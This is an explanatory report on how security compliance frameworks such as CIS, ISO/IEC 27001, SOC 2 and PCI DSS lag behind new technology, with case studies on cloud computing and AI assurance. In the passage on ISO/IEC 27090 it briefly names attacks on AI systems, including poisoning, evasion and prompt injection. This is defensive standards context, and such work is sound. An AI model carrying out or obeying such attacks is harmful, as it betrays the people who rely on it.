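# How compliance frameworks lag new technology and what that implies for AI assurance

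## How control catalogues and audits work

Security compliance means showing, against a published standard, that an organisation protects the systems and information in its care. A hospital that rents payroll software cannot inspect the supplier's computers itself, so it asks for an auditor's report, a certificate or a completed questionnaire. Each of these is based on a list of things the supplier ought to do, and the list's authors wrote it with the technology of their day in mind. Cloud computing, smartphones and containers (packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run) each forced those authors to explain, supplement or rewrite their lists, and AI is now doing the same.

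### From requirement to finding

A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation puts in place, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring staff to clear their desks at night. A control catalogue is a published list of controls or criteria against which assessors judge organisations. According to *Compliance Abuse* (Camejo, 2023), a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, a government agency or private body usually decides what information needs protection and from which threats, picks controls that reduce those risks, and publishes them. The list therefore reflects the publisher's concerns, which may differ from those of the organisations that use it. For example, the payment card industry's standard exists to stop fraud with stolen card data. It does not require backups, so Camejo points out that a company's whole data centre could burn down and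 the company would still comply.

One example of a control is the quarterly review of access rights. When people change jobs or leave, their accounts tend to remain after they are no longer needed. Safeguard 5.1 of the CIS Controls, published by the Center for Internet Security (an American nonprofit), requires an organisation to keep an inventory of all its accounts, including administrators' accounts. The inventory must show at least each person's name, username, start and stop dates and department. At least once a quarter, the organisation must check that every active account is authorised. This check covers only whether the account should exist. Safeguard 6.8 covers whether it should have its current privileges, and requires a review at least once a year. Many companies do both reviews together every quarter. The IT department exports a list of accounts and privileges, and each head of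 department marks every line "keep", "change" or "remove".

The exported lists, the signatures and the records of removed accounts are the evidence. CIS publishes a method for assessing its safeguards, and the page on Safeguard 5.1 lists the account inventory and the date of its last review among the inputs. The method can produce scores. On the safeguard for granting access, for example, an organisation with no process fails, and one with a process gets a percentage based on how many of three required elements the process includes.

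An outside auditor needs more evidence than the date of a review. The card industry's test for a similar review, reproduced on WithPCI's page on requirement A3.4.1, requires the assessor to interview the people responsible and examine the supporting documents. In practice, an auditor might pick two of the year's four reviews and ask how the IT department produced each list, since a list that omits a system provides no evidence about that system. The auditor would then pick some accounts marked "remove" and check whether they are gone from the live system.

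Suppose the third quarterly review never happened because the person who ran it was on leave. An auditor who discovers this records a finding, called an "exception", a "nonconformity" or a requirement "not in place", depending on the framework. The missed review is enough for a finding, even if nobody misused an account. But an auditor who checks two of the four quarters at random has a 50% chance of not checking the third.

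### Four security frameworks

The CIS Controls are the easiest to obtain and the least formal. CIS's *18 is the new 20* lists 18 top-level controls containing 153 safeguards, in three implementation groups. The first group holds the 56 safeguards that CIS regards as basic hygiene for any enterprise. (CIS uses "control" for the 18 headings; its safeguards are what other frameworks call controls.) CIS gives the catalogue away and does not certify organisations that adopt it, according to *CIS Controls*, a guide by the software vendor SaltyCloud. Most organisations assess themselves, so a customer usually receives the supplier's self-assessment, or at best a consultant's report.

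ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A certificate under it covers how an organisation identifies and handles risks, not whether a particular product is safe. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them, and compares its choice with a reference list in the standard's Annex A, which has held 93 controls since the 2022 edition. It must justify leaving out any control on the list. An independent certification body audits first the documents and then the practice. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year. The customer sees a page or two with the organisation's name, the scope and an expiry date. The certificate does not list minor nonconformities, which do not prevent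 certification if the organisation has an acceptable plan to correct them.

A SOC 2 report gives the customer much more information. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the organisation chooses whether to add the others. The organisation also describes its system and writes its own controls, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether those controls meet the criteria. This is an attestation, not a certificate, although many companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly between three and twelve months. The company that skipped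 its third access review could get a clean Type 1 report because its procedure was sensible, and the missed review could appear only in a Type 2 report. The customer, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement, receives the opinion and the system description, and a Type 2 report also lists every test and exception. An accountant can report several exceptions and still give a favourable opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

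PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, binds organisations by contract. A shop that signs up with a bank to accept cards agrees to comply, and must pass that duty on to suppliers that handle the card data or could affect its security. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard. Version 4.0.1, the Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), was still current in mid-2026, when the Council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. According to the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Quick Reference Guide* (2022), each card brand enforces the standard through its own programme, sets any fines, and decides who may fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and who must submit a full Report on Compliance. Most of the questionnaires cover only some of the requirements. For a full report,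 the organisation normally hires a Qualified Security Assessor, an outside firm approved by the Council.

Either route ends in an Attestation of Compliance, which a service provider should give to customers who ask for it. The name can mislead because, unlike a SOC 2 attestation, the document contains no accountant's opinion. The organisation signs it, together with the assessor if there was one.

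In the three frameworks with outside auditors, the audited organisation generally chooses and pays the auditor. In its guide, the Council calls for independent judgment but, in the same passage, advises readers to look for an assessor who fits their company's culture.

### Prescriptive requirements and general criteria

A prescriptive requirement specifies what an organisation must do, often with a number, while a general criterion sets an outcome and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it. Here is how the four frameworks treat the same subject.

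| Text | What the organisation reviews | How often |
|---|---|---|
| CIS Safeguard 5.1 | Whether each active account is authorised | At least quarterly |
| CIS Safeguard 6.8 (third implementation group only) | Whether privileges are authorised | At least yearly |
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts and privileges, vendors' included | At least every six months |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts | At an interval from the organisation's own risk analysis |
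| ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A, control 5.18 | Access rights | As the organisation's own policy lays down |
| SOC 2 criteria CC6.1 to CC6.3 | Access, within wider criteria on granting and removing it | No interval given |

Reference tables that match one framework to another can hide these differences. The Art of Service's *CIS Controls v8* lists the SOC 2 access criteria alongside PCI DSS 7.2.4, which covers the same subject. But a company that reviews access once a year could satisfy a SOC 2 accountant and fail a PCI DSS assessment.

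Camejo distinguishes frameworks with a rigid set of controls, such as PCI DSS, from frameworks such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, under which organisations are in effect audited against requirements they set themselves. This is broadly right but slightly overstated, because the SOC 2 criteria are fixed even though the controls are not, and an ISO auditor can reject a poorly justified omission. PCI DSS has also become somewhat less rigid. In version 4.0, the PCI Security Standards Council added a "customized approach" that lets an organisation meet a requirement's objective by its own method. The detailed text of requirement 7.2.4 includes the six-month interval and three other conditions, while the objective, in Securitm's copy of the standard, is only that management verifies privileges "periodically" and that someone corrects any errors. Organisations cannot use this approach for some requirements,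 including A3.4.1, the six-monthly access review for organisations that a card brand or bank has selected for extra checks.

The wording of a control determines what happens when technology changes. Prescriptive text is easy to test, and two assessors should reach the same answer, but it depends on the specific objects and figures it names. A quarterly review suits employee accounts that last for years. If software creates an account at nine in the morning and deletes it by noon, the account may never appear on a quarterly list, and the company can pass the test while missing the risk. A requirement can also stop applying when the thing it names is absent. Camejo gives an example from a rule book for US government contractors, who must wipe discs and other media that hold "controlled unclassified information" before disposing of them. Under a strict reading, a company with no such information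 complies without wiping anything.

A catalogue of general criteria, by contrast, may cover a technology it never mentions, but how well depends on the people applying it. For example, a rule that only authorised people may access sensitive data applied to cloud servers as soon as they appeared, without amendment. But the rule didn't specify what controls those servers needed, so the organisation had to propose a control and the auditor had to judge it, with little to prevent another auditor from judging differently.

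### Scope

Scope means the systems, sites and activities that an audit or certificate covers. Everything outside it stays unexamined, however good the result.

PCI DSS defines scope more strictly than ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Its scope covers the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, plus anything that could affect their security, and the assessor must check that boundary. Companies work hard to shrink the scope, for instance by isolating card systems from the rest of the network, which makes the audit smaller and reduces their exposure. Outsourcing also shrinks it, but the company remains responsible for ensuring that its supplier protects the data. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation sets the boundary itself, within limits, and it appears on the certificate. In SOC 2, the description of the system sets the boundary, and the organisation may leave out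 a supplier's controls if the report discloses the omission.

A software company might hold a certificate that covers its payroll product and later launch a chatbot. The certificate on its website is genuine, but a buyer of the chatbot can learn almost nothing from it. Buyers can check what the certificate covers by reading its scope statement, which is a sentence or two long, but they often skip it.

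### AI assurance and the American change of name

*Introduction to AI Assurance*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024, describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. In AI assurance, that something is trustworthiness, meaning whether others have good reason to rely on an AI system and those who run it. Security audits provide part of this assurance. An auditor can establish who can alter a model or read its training data, but a review of access rights does not show whether the model's answers are correct or fair.

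Two general documents on AI now exist alongside the security frameworks. One is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, a management system standard like ISO/IEC 27001 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Certification bodies audit organisations against it, and the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not the safety of any one model.

The other is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance. It is a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, organized under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising the framework and does not issue certificates for following it.

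On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The technology industry uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, but the order uses the term far more broadly. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would seem to include an ordinary spam filter.

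The order changed no requirement in any catalogue. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. The legal definition may still change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). California has ordered its agencies to keep writing "AI", and the order cannot change the titles of ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act.

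Anyone looking up American guidance will now find both "AI" and "super intelligence" used for the same thing. NIST has a project to write overlays, documents that adapt its catalogue of controls for federal systems to particular uses of AI. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project's page now lists a planned overlay for "SI Agents", but NIST did not alter the drafts linked there, which still have "AI" in their titles.

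## How standards are revised and how the lag is measured

NIST renamed its overlay project three weeks after the executive order on "super intelligence". But changing what an auditor checks usually takes years, because the bodies that own the catalogues of requirements draft, consult and vote before changing one.

### How ISO revises a standard

ISO and IEC write standards through committees of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. These bodies nominate experts to draft each standard, then vote on the draft. The latest edition of the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), in force since 5 October 2026, sets out the procedure.

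| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A group explores an idea, or a technology too immature for a standard | 24 months to reach a proposal |
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group writes working drafts | No fixed length |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft, and on further drafts until they reach consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
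| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the Draft International Standard (DIS) | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the Final Draft International Standard (FDIS), with no more technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |

To pass either of the last two votes, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Voting and commenting take only 38 weeks if there is a single committee draft and the default periods apply. Much of the remaining time goes into writing the text and answering comments, since the committee must respond to every one. Gary Hinson, a consultant and long-time member of SC 27, the subcommittee behind ISO/IEC 27001, estimates in IsecT's *27000 & 27017 updates "soon-as"* (2026) that a round of comments normally takes about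 six months or more and that six rounds are not unusual, which comes to three years.

Under the new rules, ISO and IEC will cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to 12 months. Rossi (2026) told committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that this single deadline replaces the earlier choice of tracks. ISO had published timetables of 18, 24 and 36 months for those tracks.

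ISO has long reviewed each published standard at least every five years. From May 2027, each committee will instead set a "stability date", until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, that date can be at most five years away, and each time the committee confirms the text, it can add up to 12 years. The committee can also start a revision at any time. Corrections and clarifications are quicker, but neither can extend the requirements to cover a new technology. A correction may fix a mistake but not update outdated information. A clarification is due within four weeks once the responsible group accepts the request, and it may not change any provision.

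### How the PCI Council, the AICPA and CIS do it

The PCI Security Standards Council has separate procedures for guidance and for requirements. For guidance, it often uses special interest groups. As Weisz and Bartels describe in *Guidance for Containers and Container Orchestration Tools*, member organisations propose topics, the Council sorts the proposals and puts a selection to a vote, and volunteers from the membership write the text in repeated drafts under a Council chair. The payment brands then review the text and give final approval. For the 2023 group, the steps before writing ran from September 2022 to February 2023. Such groups have produced over a dozen guidance documents since 2010, including the one on containers, but none of these documents adds a requirement to PCI DSS.

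The Council circulates drafts of the standard to member organisations and assessors for comment. Version 4.0 went through three rounds between 2019 and 2021 and came out in March 2022. Of its 64 new requirements, 51 were "future-dated", meaning assessors could treat them only as best practice until 31 March 2025. This gave companies three years' notice of the final wording.

The AICPA publishes an exposure draft, a proposed text open to public comment. Its committee did this in 2016 for the current Trust Services Criteria, issued them in 2017 and made them compulsory for reports on periods ending after mid-December 2018. Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", characteristics that a suitable control will often have. An organisation doesn't have to meet every point, so they serve as guidance even though they appear in the same document as the criteria. In 2022 the AICPA revised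 the points of focus but not the criteria, updating its advice without changing what an organisation must achieve.

CIS relies on volunteers from companies, government and universities, and its staff coordinate their work. Version 7 of the CIS Controls appeared in 2018, version 8 in 2021 and version 8.1 in 2024. Between versions, CIS publishes companion guides that explain how to apply the safeguards to a particular technology. Organizations don't have to adopt a new version by a set date unless a contract or law requires it.

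### Three lags and one starting date

All three measures of lag start from the same date, which is the chosen starting date for the technology. Guidance lag ends when the catalogue's owner first publishes official guidance on the technology. Requirement lag ends when the assessed text first includes wording on the technology, and enforcement lag ends when organisations must be assessed against that wording.

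In a hypothetical case, a technology goes on sale in January 2015. A companion guide to the standard follows in January 2018, a new edition of the standard adds a control for the technology in January 2020, and auditors must use that edition from January 2022. The guidance lag is three years, the requirement lag five and the enforcement lag seven.

If engineers had already built the technology in 2010 and we count from then, all three lags grow by five years, although nothing about the catalogue has changed. The interval between two of the milestones stays the same, so companies still had two years to prepare for the new control. Comparisons between technologies are more easily distorted. Counting cloud computing from its invention and smartphones from their wide adoption would make the cloud rules look slow only because of the choice of dates.

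The lags also measure only when a text appeared. A page of generalities stops the clock just as well as a thorough manual does.

### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 is SC 27's guidance on security threats to AI systems. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each describing the attack, its consequences and ways to detect and limit it. The attacks include poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (feeding a model inputs crafted to mislead it), prompt injection (planting instructions in text the AI system will read), stealing the model, and working out from a model's behaviour what was in its training data.

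DIN's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* dates the start of the project to 15 September 2022. Comments on the committee draft closed 18 months later, on 21 March 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) is dated April 2025, and voting on that draft closed on 10 July (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026) and published the standard on 14 October, 49 months after the project began. The project took almost 42 months to reach the approval stage, so it would have needed the extension to continue under the rules that came into force nine days before publication.

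The guidance lag depends on what one thinks the standard was late for.

| Starting date | Event | Guidance lag to 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2013 | Researchers report that tiny, invisible changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, an early demonstration of evasion | 12 years 10 months |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI offers outside developers access to its language model GPT-3, its first commercial product | 6 years 4 months |
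| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and wide public use follows | 3 years 10 months |

ChatGPT's release is a reasonable date from which to measure the lag for the chatbots that most auditors now encounter, but it makes the committee's lag look shorter. Banks and email providers were using models to detect fraud and spam long before 2022, and attackers were already trying to evade them. However, the project began eleven weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so all of the lag measured from that release comes from drafting, commenting and voting rather than from failing to notice the technology.

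The measured lag also depends on the end date chosen. ISO/IEC 42001 came out almost three years before ISO/IEC 27090, but a different subcommittee wrote it, and it does not deal with specific attacks. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it ends only the guidance lag. None of the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 mentions AI, so the requirement lag for that standard, counted from ChatGPT's release, has passed four years and is still growing.

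Hinson thinks the 27090 standard is too narrow. In IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, written while the final draft was awaiting publication, he complains that it concentrates on deliberate attacks and gives too little attention to design flaws, bugs, power failures, insiders and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. It also leaves out the use of AI for defence. He says some of this was predictable in 2022, and he is not sure why the committee kept to so few threats. But he also defends his colleagues, saying it is extremely hard to standardise a field in which risks and controls change daily when each standard takes three years or more.

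Part of his complaint is about the standard's scope, and a standard on security threats specific to AI can fairly leave power failures to the general security standards. The omission of harm to outsiders matters more to a customer, because a supplier could follow ISO/IEC 27090 in full, protect its own model well, and still sell a hospital a system that gives dangerous advice.

The slow schedule may also have improved the standard in one respect. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, three days before the project's start date. IsecT's earlier page on *ISO/IEC 27090*, which described the 2025 draft, listed the other attacks but not prompt injection. If it was a late addition, a standard finished in 2024 might have omitted one of the main ways to attack a chatbot.

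### Why revision takes so long

Some of the delay is deliberate. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, and a chair can proceed over an objection after trying in good faith to resolve it, but resolving objections takes time. Todd Carpenter directs NISO, an American body that writes standards for libraries and publishers. In NISO's *Time, Commitment, and Consensus* (2026), he recalls several projects that ran late because newcomers or outside reviewers raised problems or needs that the drafters had not considered. He sees this as the process working properly. He offers no figures and, as the head of a standards body, may be inclined to defend the process, but his explanation is plausible. For example, a drafting group of banks may not notice that a ten-person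 company cannot carry out its rule.

Stable standards help the organisations under audit, which have to train staff, buy tools and collect months of evidence. If the AICPA rewrote its criteria every quarter, a SOC 2 report on a full year would have to cover four sets of criteria, and customers would struggle to compare suppliers.

Drafters also deliberately avoid naming technologies so that the text ages more slowly. A long requirement lag therefore exaggerates the gap where a general rule already applies. For example, the rule on authorised access covered cloud servers even when the catalogue did not contain the word "cloud". Broad wording still has to be clear, and IsecT's *Standard tensions* (2025) lists translation as one cause of delay because an ISO text must make sense to specialists and managers in many countries and languages.

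Other delays serve no such purpose. Volunteers with full-time jobs do most of the standards work, and Carpenter reports that for two decades employers have been cutting the resources they give it. Companies struggle to calculate what they gain from taking part, and they may withdraw their support when a manager who believed in the work leaves.

Revision schedules also cause delays. According to the certification body DQS, until July 2026 the committee could change the shared vocabulary of the ISO/IEC 27000 family only by revising the whole parent standard. In 2022 the third edition of ISO/IEC 27001 was delayed further for a reason unrelated to security. It had to fit ISO's revised template for all management system standards, as Hinson explained in SecAware blog's *Standards development* (2022).

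Commercial and national interests also slow standards work. Carpenter attributes more than 80% of the obstacles to social causes, including business aims, policy goals and personalities. He writes that committees can usually compromise on technical questions, but companies rarely give way when a standard competes with their own product. The new 36-month limit may not help. In IsecT's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, Hinson warns that a national body could drag out arguments over side issues until a standard it dislikes misses the deadline and is cancelled. He also expects some standards to come out less polished.

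### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Scholars of law and technology call the wider mismatch the "pacing problem", which is the subtitle of a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Its premise is that science and technology are speeding up while legal and ethical oversight slows down. Private standards bodies share this concern, although they should be less affected because they don't need a parliament to act. NISO's *Accelerating the Standards Process (Because AI Can’t Wait)* (2025) argued that a development cycle of three or four years was too slow to keep up with technological change.

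Shortening the lag by writing rules sooner is hard, for reasons David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage reproduced in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, he observes that a technology is controllable in its early stages, but that people then know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only once people have built them into products and spread them through the economy, which also makes them hard to alter.

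Some writers would act early despite this ignorance. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) objects to such calls, quoting one writer who wanted to regulate AI "early and often". Hinson similarly objects that a premature standard can push markets and users in the wrong direction.

Password rules show how long an outdated requirement can last. In 2003 NIST advised organisations to make people change their passwords regularly, though it had little data on how people choose them. Many users changed only a digit at the end. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, and its main author, Bill Burr, said he regretted much of it. PCI DSS 4.0.1 still requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only proof of identity, unless the organisation continuously analyses the account's security instead. Once a practice is in a catalogue,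 companies build procedures around it, auditors test for it, and removing it takes another revision.

That is a good argument against early requirements but a weaker one against early guidance, which an organisation can ignore if it turns out to be wrong. ISO's rules let a committee respond to an urgent need by issuing a Publicly Available Specification, which requires a simple majority in a single eight-week ballot. The committee must convert the document into another type within six years or let it lapse.

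## Cloud computing in the control catalogues

On 25 August 2006 Amazon opened a public trial of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rented out virtual machines by the hour. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them for different customers. Hosting companies had rented out servers for years, and Salesforce had sold business software over the web since about 2000, but EC2 let anyone with a credit card start a server in minutes and delete it a few hours later. Its launch is a reasonable date from which to measure how late the catalogues were.

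### The computer room that the catalogues assumed

The older catalogues were written for a company with its own computer room. The company owned the hardware, could define the boundary of its network, and could let an auditor examine anything inside that boundary.

Requirement 2.2.1 of PCI DSS allowed only one primary function per server, so a company had to put its web server and its database on separate machines. It was unclear whether a physical machine running ten virtual ones counted as one server or ten. An assessor who counted one would fail a company for running its web server and database as separate virtual machines on the same hardware. The company could propose a compensating control, a substitute safeguard, but it could not be sure the assessor would accept it.

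The network boundary also became harder to draw, because a company's virtual machines in a public cloud share hardware with those of other customers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2013) advises companies to treat the other customers' machines as untrusted networks, because outsiders cannot check whether those machines are badly patched, already compromised or malicious.

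Inspection was a bigger problem. A provider with thousands of customers can't show each one's auditor around its data centres, and one customer's auditor normally has no right to examine another customer's systems. In 2009 Amazon was still advising a customer to keep card numbers on the customer's own servers, where an assessor could visit them. Version 2.0 of the standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2010), let providers either undergo their own assessment and show customers the evidence, or have their services reviewed during every customer's assessment. Only a provider with few customers could manage the repeated reviews. Amazon had itself assessed and announced in December 2010 that it had passed. Its customers and their assessors then relied on a document from that assessment instead of inspecting the data centres themselves.

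### Shared responsibility

Shared responsibility divides controls between a service provider and its customer. In the cloud, the division depends mainly on how much of the system the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, such as EC2, the customer rents virtual machines and installs its own software on them. With platform as a service, the provider usually runs the operating system and programming tools as well, and the customer supplies an application. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based payroll.

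Suppose a shop stores card numbers in the cloud. The typical division below draws on the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2018).

| Control | Infrastructure | Platform | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Shop patches operating systems and applications; provider patches the equipment underneath | Provider usually patches the operating system; shop patches its application | Provider patches everything; shop checks that it does so promptly |
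| Encryption keys | Shop chooses the encryption and can keep the keys | Shop chooses the encryption and can keep the keys | Provider usually controls stored data, often including the keys |
| Logging | Provider logs the equipment; shop logs its own virtual machines | Provider logs the equipment; shop logs its own environment | Provider keeps nearly all logs; shop may see log-ons and account changes |
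| Physical security | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Whoever holds the encryption keys can read the data. If the shop encrypts card numbers in its own data centre, keeps the keys there and sends only the encrypted numbers to the cloud, readable card numbers never exist in the cloud, and fewer requirements apply to the provider. If the provider has both the encrypted data and the keys, every applicable requirement covers its environment.

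Providers define their own services, so two products with the same label may divide the work differently. In its 2013 guidelines, the PCI Security Standards Council describes how patching can fail when the customer assumes the provider patches everything, while the provider patches only its own infrastructure and assumes the customer patches the operating systems. Nobody then patches the operating systems, though each party could honestly report that it had done its share.

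The PCI Security Standards Council explains that under PCI DSS 4.0.1, using a compliant provider doesn't make a customer compliant. A customer can meet requirement 12.8, on managing suppliers, even if its provider isn't compliant, as long as it monitors the provider's compliance status. However, if the provider fails a requirement it performs for the customer, the customer fails it too. The customer also remains responsible for its own share of the work, including settings like those of the misconfigured firewall behind the 2019 Capital One breach.

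### PCI DSS, 2010 to 2025

The PCI Security Standards Council dealt with virtual machines before it dealt with the cloud. In version 2.0 of PCI DSS, due for publication on 28 October 2010, it added virtual machines and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) to the "system components" that the standard covers. It also added a note to requirement 2.2.1 allowing one primary function per virtual component, which settled whether a machine hosting ten virtual servers counted as one server or ten. The Council's *PCI DSS 2.0 and PA-DSS 2.0 Summary of Changes* classed both changes as "additional guidance" and not as new requirements, since the Council considered virtual machines already covered by the standard.

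In eWeek's *PCI Updates Data Security Standard to Clarify Virtualization Rules* (2010), Hemma Prafullchandra of the software company HyTrust said the old PCI rules had "stymied" organisations' cloud plans. HyTrust sold security products for virtual machines and stood to gain from the change. But Prafullchandra sat on the PCI Council's virtualisation group, and SecurityWeek's *PCI DSS v2.0 May Accelerate Adoption of Virtualization* also mentions organisations that might have been waiting for the Council to treat a virtual machine as a server. Neither article gives figures, so it is unclear how many projects the old wording delayed.

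The Council then published three supplements on virtualisation and the cloud. Like its other guidance, they did not replace any requirement, so an assessor could not fail a company just for ignoring them.

The PCI Security Standards Council announced its *PCI DSS Virtualization Guidelines* on 14 June 2011, and much of the document deals with scope. If one virtual machine handles card data, the hypervisor beneath it is always in scope, and every other virtual machine on that hypervisor generally is too. This is because an attacker who controls the hypervisor can reach all the machines it runs. The document also has a few pages on the cloud, with a table dividing responsibilities by type of service. The Council warned in those pages that some cloud services might be unable to comply at all, and told customers to require rigorous evidence from providers.

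The 2013 guidelines went further and divided the standard's twelve main requirements between provider and customer. For infrastructure services, the customer alone was responsible for two requirements, the provider alone was responsible for one (physical access), and they shared the other nine. For software services, the provider was responsible for eight and they shared four. The Council added that if a provider cannot prove that it isolates its customers from one another, every customer on the shared system would need to pass an assessment before any one of them could rely on the result. The Council thought this would probably make compliance unachievable.

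Part of this advice soon became binding. In version 3.0, released in November 2013, the PCI Security Standards Council (2013) added requirement 12.8.5, which makes a company record which requirements each service provider manages and which it manages itself. Requirement 12.9 requires providers to acknowledge their responsibilities to customers in writing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) told clients that 12.9 would remain best practice until 30 June 2015 and bind providers afterwards. Neither requirement had to mention the cloud, because the same confusion can arise with any supplier.

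The PCI Security Standards Council did not revise its cloud guidelines until April 2018, five years after the first edition. By then its members had more experience of assessing clouds. The revision added guidance on finding vulnerabilities and new technical notes, including a passage on containers, and expanded the advice on investigating incidents. A customer may shut down a compromised virtual machine before anyone notices the breach, leaving investigators little or nothing to examine. Auditors also struggle to choose a sample when machines start and stop all day. The guidelines describe these problems in detail but only partly solve them, and the Council notes that many providers may not give their customers a right to audit.

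The word "cloud" entered the standard's definition of scope in version 4.0, published in March 2022. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) classes this as clarification too. The Council made more substantial changes elsewhere in that version. It replaced "firewalls" and "routers" with "network security controls", which suits customers who filter traffic through settings in a provider's web console instead of managing a firewall. It also added requirements for providers whose customers share systems. They must separate their own environment from their customers', confirm through penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) that customers cannot reach one another, and support customers who need their own penetration tests. These requirements became binding on 31 March 2025. Version 4.0 as a whole had become compulsory a year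 earlier, when the Council retired version 3.2.1, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change*.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion standards

ISO and IEC first issued guidance on cloud computing and waited years to revise the certifiable standard, ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27018, published in August 2014, covers public cloud providers that handle personal data on a customer's instructions. ISO/IEC 27017, published on 30 November 2015, covers cloud security in general, for both customers and providers. Both build on ISO/IEC 27002, the guide to the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation could add the cloud controls to its own list and have its certification body check them, but ISO/IEC 27001 did not require it to.

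The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had no control specifically for cloud services. But it had five controls on suppliers and required every certified organisation to assess its own risks, so a careful auditor could already question a company that ignored the risks of its cloud services. The October 2022 edition added control 5.23, which requires processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services, in line with the organisation's own security requirements. The control applies to cloud customers and is general, so a company still decides for itself whether to keep its own encryption keys or which logs to demand from a provider.

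Certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new edition, so a company could hold a valid certificate under the 2013 list for three years after ISO and IEC replaced it.

The cloud guidance then had to be updated to match the reorganised controls. The third edition of ISO/IEC 27018, published in August 2025 (ISO, 2025), reflects the 2022 version of ISO/IEC 27002, according to IsecT. ISO/IEC 27017 took longer. ISO confirmed the old edition on 27 October 2024 (Genorma, *ISO/IEC 27017:2015*, 2015). Voting on the draft of its replacement ran from 3 February to 28 April 2025, according to the draft's cover (ISO, 2025), and the new edition came out on 27 July 2026 (EVS, *ISO/IEC 27017:2026*, 2026). For more than four years, readers had to match cloud guidance organised under the old control numbers to a catalogue with new ones.

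Coordination caused some of the delay. Two ISO/IEC subcommittees, an International Telecommunication Union study group and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, worked on the revision. IsecT says that working together required careful scheduling.

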